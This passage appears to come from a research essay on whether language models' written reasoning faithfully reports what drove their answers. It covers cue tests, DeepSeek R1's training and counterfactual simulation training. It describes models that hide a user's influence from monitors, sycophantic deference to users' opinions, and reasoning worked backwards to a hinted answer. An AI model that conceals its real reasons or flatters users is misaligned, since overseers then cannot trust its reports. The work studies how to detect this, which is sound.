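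Arcuschin and colleagues warn that unfaithful reasoning is harder to detect where several answers are justifiable, as they usually are in conversation. Researchers might still detect it by reversing the question, for example by describing the same quarrel to a model twice, once from each person's side. If the model sides with the user both times but cites loyalty in one case and honesty in the other, the stated principle probably isn't what determines its verdict.

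### Does silence prove that reasoning is unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that researchers conclude too much from the cue test. A short text can't list everything that happens in a network, so a model that doesn't mention a cue may have given an incomplete explanation rather than a false one. They tested three small models, and later two larger ones, using a professor's opinion, tags containing the answer, and black squares as cues. The small models failed to acknowledge the cue in at least 80 per cent of the cases where they switched answers.

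They then applied other tests to the cases where the reasoning did not mention the cue. In one, they replaced the reasoning with three dots, and the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 per cent for one small model. The reasoning therefore affected the answer in those cases.

They also measured how much of the cue's influence passed through the reasoning. In the formulas below, p is the probability the model assigns to the cued answer, first given the question and then the reasoning:

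Direct effect = p(cued question, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

Indirect effect = p(original question, reasoning written with the cue) − p(original question, original reasoning)

Suppose p is 0.10 for the original question with the original reasoning. Adding the cue to the question while keeping that reasoning raises p to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. If the model sees the original question with the reasoning it wrote under the cue's influence, p is 0.45, so the indirect effect is 0.35. The reasoning would therefore push the model towards the cued answer even after the cue was removed from the question. When the cue was the professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect in all three small models and on all three sets of questions, although the reasoning didn't acknowledge the professor.

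This is good evidence that the silent reasoning influenced the answer. But reading the reasoning may still not show why the model gave that answer. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. A trace of the model's internal activity showed that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because this would lead to 4. A value like this can influence the final answer while obscuring where that answer came from.

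Zaman and Srivastava also argue that models often mention the cue if they get more chances. They generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the probability that at least one of k switched responses would acknowledge the cue. For the professor's opinion, the probability reached almost 90 per cent for Gemma 3 4B with 16 responses, but stayed below 50 per cent for the other small models. They interpret the increase as a sign that the model's shorter account had left the cue out for lack of space.

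However, the probability would increase even if each acknowledgement were a matter of luck. If a model acknowledges the cue 10 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one acknowledgement in 16 independent responses is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 per cent, but a user normally sees only one response. For the tags and the black squares, extra responses made little difference in the small models. Zaman and Srivastava consider this evidence against luck, but we would also expect it if the chance of an acknowledgement were close to zero each time.

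The language model that judged these responses was also unreliable. Only 36 per cent of the responses it classified as acknowledging the cue actually did, and it missed 69 per cent of the responses that did acknowledge it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests using only responses that contained no words from the cue, and reached the same conclusions. They don't report a similar check for the test with repeated responses, where wrongly classifying one of 16 responses as an acknowledgement is enough to change the result.

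Their objection does show that "unfaithful" is too broad a description of every response that leaves out the cue, since a response can omit the professor and still contain steps that the model used. But Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to include every critical cause, and a cue that changes the answer is hard to dismiss as a minor detail. An explanation that omits the user's opinion fails a monitor that is trying to find out whether that opinion swayed the reply, even if we call the explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful.

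### What an acknowledgement leaves open

A model can also acknowledge a cue that made no difference. Chua and Evans checked for this by looking at all the responses that attributed the answer to the cue, including those where the model would have given the same answer anyway. When the professor caused the reasoning version of Gemini to switch answers, the model acknowledged the influence 68 per cent of the time. But the professor had changed the answer in only 24 per cent of the cases where the model claimed this influence, compared with 63 per cent for R1.

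In the first invented example, a model that ended every response with "Your opinion influenced me" would acknowledge all 50 switches and score 100 per cent. It would also say this in the 150 cases where the opinion didn't change the answer. Anyone training models to admit cues therefore has to count false admissions as well as missing ones.

Even a true admission covers only the influence that the researchers tested. If a model writes, "You think this is none of your business, and people also have a right to privacy," the user's opinion may have influenced the reply while the point about privacy played no part in it. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged 84.9 per cent of influential cues in Young's study. But when Basu and Chakraborty removed single sentences from its reasoning on other tasks, its verdict on a review changed only 0.3 per cent of the time and its answer to a mathematics problem 10.9 per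 cent. A high acknowledgement rate therefore doesn't show that the rest of a model's rationale is faithful.

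## How training on rationales changes them

Developers rarely train a model on every rationale they collect. They keep some, rewrite others and discard the rest, and the model learns to write the kind they kept. Suppose a user sends the overdose message and adds that strangers' problems are none of their business. The opinion sways the model, which approves of the silence and gives the rationale "People have a right to privacy." Whether this rationale stays in the training data depends on what the developers select for:

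| Developers select for | Their test | Does the rationale stay? |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Is the text clear and in one language? | Yes |
| Correctness | Is the reply right? | Only if the reply passes, whatever the rationale |
| Adherence to a rule | Does the rationale apply the written policy? | Only if the policy puts privacy first |
| Faithfulness | Does the rationale show that the opinion mattered? | No |

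Only the faithfulness test concerns what caused the reply. Most evidence on how these choices affect rationales comes from question answering and mathematics, so it may not apply to conversation.

### Reasoning that people can read

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two reasoning models, R1 and R1-Zero. R1 learned from written examples of reasoning before its reinforcement learning, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning alone, according to the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Software rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers in mathematics, coding and logic, and for placing its reasoning between the right markers, but not for the content of that reasoning. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

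DeepSeek trained R1 on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style before applying reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the examples included R1-Zero's own reasoning, which human annotators had corrected, though the exact composition of the data is unknown. Annotators can correct a calculation or a clumsy sentence, but they cannot see how R1-Zero reached its answer. Their corrections may therefore improve the argument without making it a more accurate description of what the model did.

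DeepSeek also added a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

If 300 of 400 words are in English and the target is English, the reward is 0.75. Adding this reward made the model slightly less accurate, but DeepSeek accepted that because people prefer reasoning they can read. In a later stage, DeepSeek discarded reasoning with mixed languages or long paragraphs and kept only responses with correct answers. An invented account in fluent English would pass all these checks if its answer was correct.

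Readability still matters for oversight, because a monitor can't learn much from text it can't follow. R1's training could have made its reasoning easier to monitor even if it left faithfulness unchanged. But a readable style can make reasoning seem more trustworthy than it is. DeepSeek warns in a revised version of its paper that R1's vivid style mostly reflects choices by the company's engineers and may lead users to trust the model too much.

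The same paper describes training data closer to ordinary dialogue. About 178,000 of the roughly 805,000 examples in R1's main fine-tuning set covered general requests such as creative writing and role play. For some of the requests outside mathematics and coding, DeepSeek had another model, DeepSeek-V3, write out its thinking before the reply. DeepSeek asked for short paragraphs, a natural tone, and an opening that considered who the user was and what they needed, including unstated needs. Annotators then checked the outputs for accuracy.

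DeepSeek reports that these "artificial reasoning traces" helped the model interpret what users wanted, which benefits its replies. R1's thinking may open with a sympathetic analysis of the user because it learned from V3's accounts of users' needs, which opened that way. DeepSeek also says that R1 may be limited in longer conversations because most of the examples were single exchanges.

### What human rationales add

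Some human rationales reveal the answer without giving a reason for it. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022), an early study of common-sense questions, distinguishes these from rationales that provide useful background knowledge. One question in the CoS-E dataset asks where to find a cheap book, and the rationale for the answer "discount store" is just "discount shop retail shop". Another asks what wouldn't be true of a basketball with a hole in it. Its rationale, "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it", provides a fact that leads to the answer, "full of air".

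Only 59 of the 1,221 CoS-E rationales that the researchers sorted were useful in this way, adding background knowledge without leaking the answer. About 88 per cent added no background knowledge. ECQA, a more carefully written dataset, added background knowledge more often but also leaked more answers. In a sample of 120 questions, judges found background knowledge in 86 per cent of ECQA's rationales and 30 per cent of CoS-E's, and leaked answers in 83 and 43 per cent respectively.

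Sun and colleagues then trained T5, a small language model, to answer the questions. Without rationales in training or testing, it got 57 per cent right. After training with CoS-E rationales on 5 per cent of the examples, it got 73 per cent right when it also received the human rationale for each test question. Much of this gain came from rationales that leaked the answer. On questions whose rationales leaked the answer and added nothing else, accuracy reached 89 per cent.

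For the 59 rationales with knowledge and no leak, accuracy rose from 41 to 60 per cent, or about 11 more correct answers. Sun and colleagues describe this as a 47 per cent improvement, which is a relative figure. Some of the gain may come just from learning to handle the extra text, because the model that scored 41 per cent had never trained with rationales, and receiving them during the test lowered its accuracy on the full test from 57 to 46 per cent.

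A dialogue model has no human rationale to read when it replies to a new message, so it has to write its own. In this study, T5's accuracy never exceeded 47 per cent when it trained on and received rationales generated by another T5 model, compared with 57 per cent without any rationales. Current models write much better rationales, so the size of this loss has little relevance to them. But a model's improvement with human rationales is still weak evidence of how well it will use its own.

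T5 also learned an unintended pattern from ECQA, whose rationales always explain the correct option first and then reject the others. After training on 5 per cent of them, T5 got 94 per cent of the questions right when the rationales' sentences were in their usual order, but 77 per cent when the researchers shuffled them. The model had relied partly on which option came first. An editing test would have shown that its answers depended on the rationale, but a reader would have been wrong to assume that they depended only on the reasons in it.

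### Reasoning that cites a rule

In December 2024, OpenAI described deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before it replies. Developers first give a model the policy and a user's request, and the model works out which parts of the policy apply. A second model with access to the policy grades the reasoning and the reply, and the developers keep the best examples. They then remove the policy from the prompts and train on these examples, so the model learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, they train the model further with reinforcement learning.

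This resembles ProsocialDialog, but uses a company's policy instead of a worker's rule of thumb. The policy gives the model much more detail to use. For example, a policy can distinguish a user who wants to hurt someone from one who feels guilty about failing to help, while the rule of thumb "You should look out for others" applies to both.

OpenAI measured whether the trained models refused harmful requests, resisted attempts to trick them and still answered harmless questions. These tests of the models' replies can show that training on policy-based reasoning makes a model behave more safely, but not that the rule it cites caused a particular reply. A model could refuse because of the word "overdose" and then quote the correct paragraph of the policy, and a grader would have no reason to reject the example.

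Such training may still connect a model's stated principles to its conduct. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, learning to state ethical principles improved a model's behaviour. But a good safety score alone doesn't show that training has made this connection.

Developers also have to decide whether the systems that grade a model's replies should see its reasoning. Rewarding reasoning for looking acceptable can make it less informative, because a model can earn the reward by leaving out whatever looks bad. For this reason, OpenAI hid the reasoning from the grader during the reinforcement learning stage of deliberative alignment, and it was still hiding reasoning from graders in September 2026. For R1, DeepSeek applied its helpfulness reward only to the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but its harmlessness reward covered the reasoning too.

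If developers have already trained a model on examples selected for citing the policy correctly, the model will tend to produce similar citations even if they hide its reasoning from the grader during later reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding correct answers

If developers reward only the answer, the model has no direct incentive to make its reasoning accurate. Basu and Chakraborty cite a finding that this kind of reward lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy, and conclude that it actively encourages unfaithful reasoning.

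The figure comes from *RFEval* by Han, Lee and Do (2026), whose results are more limited. They tested open-weight models on 7,186 problems in areas such as mathematics, law and reviewing scientific papers, but not dialogue. For each problem, they had OpenAI's o3 write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. They then inserted this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning and let the model continue.

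A model passes a problem if it meets three conditions. First, its original reasoning and answer must agree. Second, its output after the insertion must also be consistent, so it may change position only if it identifies what was wrong with the earlier reasoning. Third, the inserted argument must change the model's position in its reasoning or its answer. The score is the share of problems the model passes, excluding those where it already favoured the wrong answer.

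To study the effect of training, Han and colleagues compared released versions of two small models:

| Training | MiMo-7B (%) | Olmo-3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3 | 65.9 |
| Fine-tuning on written examples | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7 | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3 | 50.9 |

The drop of 10 to 14 points, measured between the fine-tuned models and the last row, appears when reinforcement learning follows fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning alone barely changed the score in the one family tested, although the score for that version covers a smaller share of the problems. Basu and Chakraborty leave out the condition that fine-tuning comes first, which makes the result sound like a general effect of rewarding correct answers.

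Han and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning reward different things. Fine-tuning raises the probability of a whole text in which the reasoning leads to the answer, while the usual reinforcement learning rewards depend only on the format and the final answer. A model that silently abandons its reasoning and gives the right answer therefore loses no reward in reinforcement learning. But this doesn't explain why the version of MiMo trained only with reinforcement learning hardly changed.

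The scoring rule also fails some responses that most people would call good reasoning. If a model reads the inserted argument, points out the error and returns to its original answer, its output is consistent, but it fails under the formula because neither its position nor its answer has changed. Reinforcement learning often teaches models to check their work, as it did with R1-Zero, and a model that became better at openly correcting mistakes would score lower. This probably isn't the main cause of low scores, since Han and colleagues found that most failures came from outputs that contradicted themselves after the insertion, but they don't report how much these corrections contributed to the drop.

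In Basu and Chakraborty's own results, however, removing a single sentence of reasoning changed answers most often in models they describe as trained by reinforcement learning. On mathematics problems, the rate was 88 per cent for o4-mini and 91 to 93 per cent for two versions of R1, but 9 per cent for GPT-5.4. They conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is the strongest predictor of faithfulness in their sample.

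This comparison also has a problem, because the versions of R1 they tested learned to reason by imitation, much as a model learns from a dataset of rationales. Those versions have 32 and 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek made its R1 models of those sizes by training smaller models on R1's outputs, without reinforcement learning at that stage. If their answers really depend on each step, imitation can produce that dependence. The remaining example is o4-mini, whose scores may partly reflect unusable answers to edited prompts.

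The two studies also measure different properties. A model can depend on every step of a calculation and still silently correct an error that someone inserts. Such a model would score well on Basu and Chakraborty's measure and badly on Han and colleagues' measure. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that rewarding correct answers makes reasoning more or less faithful.

Basu and Chakraborty propose training a model to depend on its written reasoning by removing a random step and rewarding the model if its answer changes. In a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 200 mathematics problems, the average reward was higher than with other methods. But a model could earn this reward by becoming so fragile that removing any sentence changes its answer. This would make the model less reliable, and its reasoning wouldn't necessarily tell readers more.

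### Training a model to reveal what it would have done

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards rationales that let another model, the simulator, predict how the first model would answer a changed question. This is closer to what a reader needs. The method does grade the reasoning, which OpenAI avoids in reinforcement learning, but the grade depends on whether the simulator's prediction is right. A rationale stating that the model chose its answer to flatter the user can therefore score higher than one that gives a more respectable reason.

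Hase and Potts used questions with two possible answers. To illustrate each step with the overdose exchange, we can sort replies into those that urge the speaker to get help and those that approve of the silence. The replies and rationales below are invented.

The method starts by giving the model the overdose message with and without the cue "I think strangers' problems are none of my business". The model approves of the silence when the cue is present and urges the speaker to get help when it is absent, so the cue probably changed its reply. Its rationale when the cue is present is "People have a right to privacy."

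The simulator then reads the first message, the rationale and the reply, and predicts the reply to the second message. If x₁ and x₂ are the two inputs, u₁ and u₂ the model's replies, r the rationale for the first reply and g the simulator, the score is:

score = 1 if g(x₁, r, u₁, x₂) = u₂, and 0 otherwise

A simulator that relies on the point about privacy will predict that the model approves of the silence in both cases. That prediction is wrong, so the rationale scores 0. Hase and Potts also run the simulator without the rationale. The rationale helped if the simulator is right only with it, and hurt if the simulator is right only without it.

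Next, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the rationale. It receives both inputs, both replies and a description of the cue, and must keep the original reply. A successful version might be "The stranger could have died, so I would urge you to get help. But you think this is none of your business, so I'll agree with you." From this, the simulator can predict that the model would urge the speaker to get help if the opinion were removed. The copy has ten attempts to produce a rationale that passes.

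If the user's opinion had made no difference, the rewritten rationale would have to state that. Otherwise, the model could earn the reward by always attributing its answer to that opinion, which would produce the kind of false admissions that Chua and Evans measured.

Finally, the model trains on the good rationale and against the misleading one. With r⁺ and u⁺ for the good rationale and its reply, and r⁻ and u⁻ for the misleading one and its reply, the loss is:

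L = −w log p(r⁺, u⁺ | x) − λw log(1 − p(r⁻, u⁻ | x) + ε)

The first term is the usual training loss, which falls as the good example becomes more probable, and the second falls as the misleading example becomes less probable. Hase and Potts set λ to 0.4, so the second term counts less than the first. The small number ε keeps the logarithm finite. The weight w is 5 for rationales that were actively helpful or harmful.

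For example, if w is 1 and the model assigns a probability of 0.01 to the honest rationale and its reply and 0.60 to the misleading one, the loss is 4.6 + 0.4, or about 5.0. If training reverses the two probabilities, the loss falls to about 0.5. Real rationales are long, so their probabilities are far smaller, but training pushes them in the same directions.

The researchers repeat the process for up to six rounds. They also train on many of the model's original responses to the inputs without a cue, to keep its ordinary answers stable. Otherwise, the simulator's predictions might improve because the model had changed its answers.

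### Large gains with cues

Hase and Potts measured how well a monitor could tell from a model's reasoning whether a cue had influenced its answer. Their score, the G-mean, is the square root of the g-mean² that OpenAI uses. Training raised the score for GPT-OSS-120B by about 35 points on exam questions and by 31 to 48 points on four other sets of questions. One of these sets tests whether the model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Before training, the monitor detected 12 per cent of the cases in this set where a cue had changed the answer. After training, it detected 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent.

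The gains extended to cues and topics absent from training. When the smaller GPT-OSS-20B trained only on exam questions with cues, the G-mean rose from 25 to 72 per cent on medical questions and from 36 to 64 per cent on moral judgements about everyday situations. The moral judgements include personal dilemmas that people posted online, so this test is the closest of these to conversation.

In one dilemma, a woman eats a doughnut her husband was saving for the morning, asks whether this was morally unacceptable, and says she thinks it wasn't. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B noted her opinion, reasoned that it was a minor matter and answered no, without stating that her opinion had affected the answer. After training, it reasoned that most people would find the act inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes. It then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective",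 and answered no.

The model was as sycophantic as before, but a monitor could now detect it. Hase and Potts intended this, because they want the rationale to report the cue's influence whether or not that influence is desirable. A developer who wants the model to stop approving of the silence about the overdose would have to train it further, then check that it had stopped giving in to opinions and not just stopped admitting it.

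The method can even make cues change a model's answer more often. A training example that includes a statement that a cue changed the answer also includes the changed answer, and training makes both more probable. Hase and Potts found that larger weights could have this effect. They chose a weight of 5 because it kept how often this happened roughly constant in sufficiently large models. Accuracy usually fell by only 1 or 2 points.

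Asking the model for honesty helped less than training it. Describing the simulation test in the prompt raised Qwen3-235B's G-mean by 11 points, while training raised it by 36. The model could therefore report some of the cues that influenced it before training, and training made it do so much more often.

Rewriting was also faster than waiting for the model to produce a good rationale by chance. With rewriting, GPT-OSS-120B reached a G-mean of 78 per cent in two hours. Reinforcement learning with eight attempts per question and no rewriting took more than ten hours to reach the same level, about five times as long. It also generalised less well, reaching about 67 per cent on new cues compared with 81 per cent for rewriting.

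Reinforcement learning lengthened the average rationale from 137 to 187 words, while rewriting left it almost unchanged at 133. A rationale with the right information can therefore be useful without being longer. This is encouraging for dialogue, where developers may not want long reasoning before every reply, although 133 words is still far longer than a rule of thumb.

### How this differs from teaching a model to mention cues

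An earlier method, verbalization fine-tuning, also trains models on rewritten rationales. Miles Turpin and colleagues developed it in 2025 to make models' reasoning disclose when they exploit flaws in how developers score them. As Hase and Potts describe it, a language model judges whether the reasoning mentions a cue that influenced the answer. If the reasoning doesn't, a language model rewrites it to mention the cue, and the researchers then train the original model on the rewritten version.

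Verbalization fine-tuning uses a judge to check whether the text mentions the influence, whereas counterfactual simulation training checks whether a reader can correctly predict what the model would do without the cue. Counterfactual simulation training also teaches the model not to claim an influence that wasn't there, and makes misleading rationales less likely. In a comparison on exam questions, it raised the G-mean by 27 points, compared with 5 for verbalization fine-tuning. It detected more of the real influences and produced fewer false alarms.

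Hase and Potts ran this comparison themselves, using their own version of the older method and a measure close to what their method rewards. Turpin and colleagues designed the older method mainly to reduce the number of influences a monitor misses. The 22-point difference is large, but a comparison by a third group would be more convincing.

### Smaller gains on other questions

Many influences on a conversational reply are less obvious than an added opinion. Hase and Potts also tested more general changes, such as reversing a question or adding a fact, and for these the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points.

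This small gain didn't always come from better rationales. On two question sets, the simulator improved just as much without seeing the rationale, because the model's answers had become easier to predict. On the other two, the advantage from reading the rationale grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on one and from 1.5 to 3 points on the other. On general exam questions, the simulator's accuracy fell slightly.

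In one successful case, the model had to decide whether it follows that a man with a backpack who is looking at white objects on the ground is hiking. Before training, it answered no because he might be in a street. The changed version put him on a mountain trail, and the simulator predicted that the answer would change, but the model still answered no. After training, the model's reason was that he could be just standing there, which let the simulator predict both answers.

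A further experiment by Hase and Potts suggests why such cases are hard to produce. They moved the cue to the second input, so the model had to explain in advance how it would react to a cue it hadn't seen. It had to guess which cue to discuss, and was often wrong. A rationale can't cover every possible change to the input, and a model that has no information about what a reader will want to predict can't determine which of its many influences to mention.

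The same problem would arise with the overdose message. A reader might want to know how the model would reply if the speaker were a child or a doctor, or if the stranger had survived. A short rationale could address one or two of these. Training pairs that vary the user's opinion would teach the model to report opinions, but might not teach it to report that a spelling mistake led it to soften its tone. Hase and Potts found no transfer between their cues and the more general changes.

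The method also did poorly with cues against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, training raised the G-mean from 34 to 72 per cent for cues favouring an answer, but only from 53 to 57 per cent for cues against one. The model learned the training examples perfectly but generalized poorly to new questions. Hase and Potts compare this to older evidence that language models handle negation badly, but they haven't established the cause.

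People often tell a model what they don't want to hear. A user might write, "Please don't tell me I should have called an ambulance." If this makes the model leave out that advice, a monitor needs to detect this, because the user may face the same situation again. The training that worked well for statements like "I think the answer is no" may not make the model mention this influence.

The admissions may also follow a formula. Under the rewriting instructions, the model first argues for the answer it would give without the cue and then defers to the cue. A model can learn to write this way without having weighed that answer and the cue in that order. To test whether the reply depends on the admission, researchers could delete the sentence in which the trained model defers to the user and see whether it then gives the other answer. If it does, the model has learned to base its reply on the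 admission as well as to write it.
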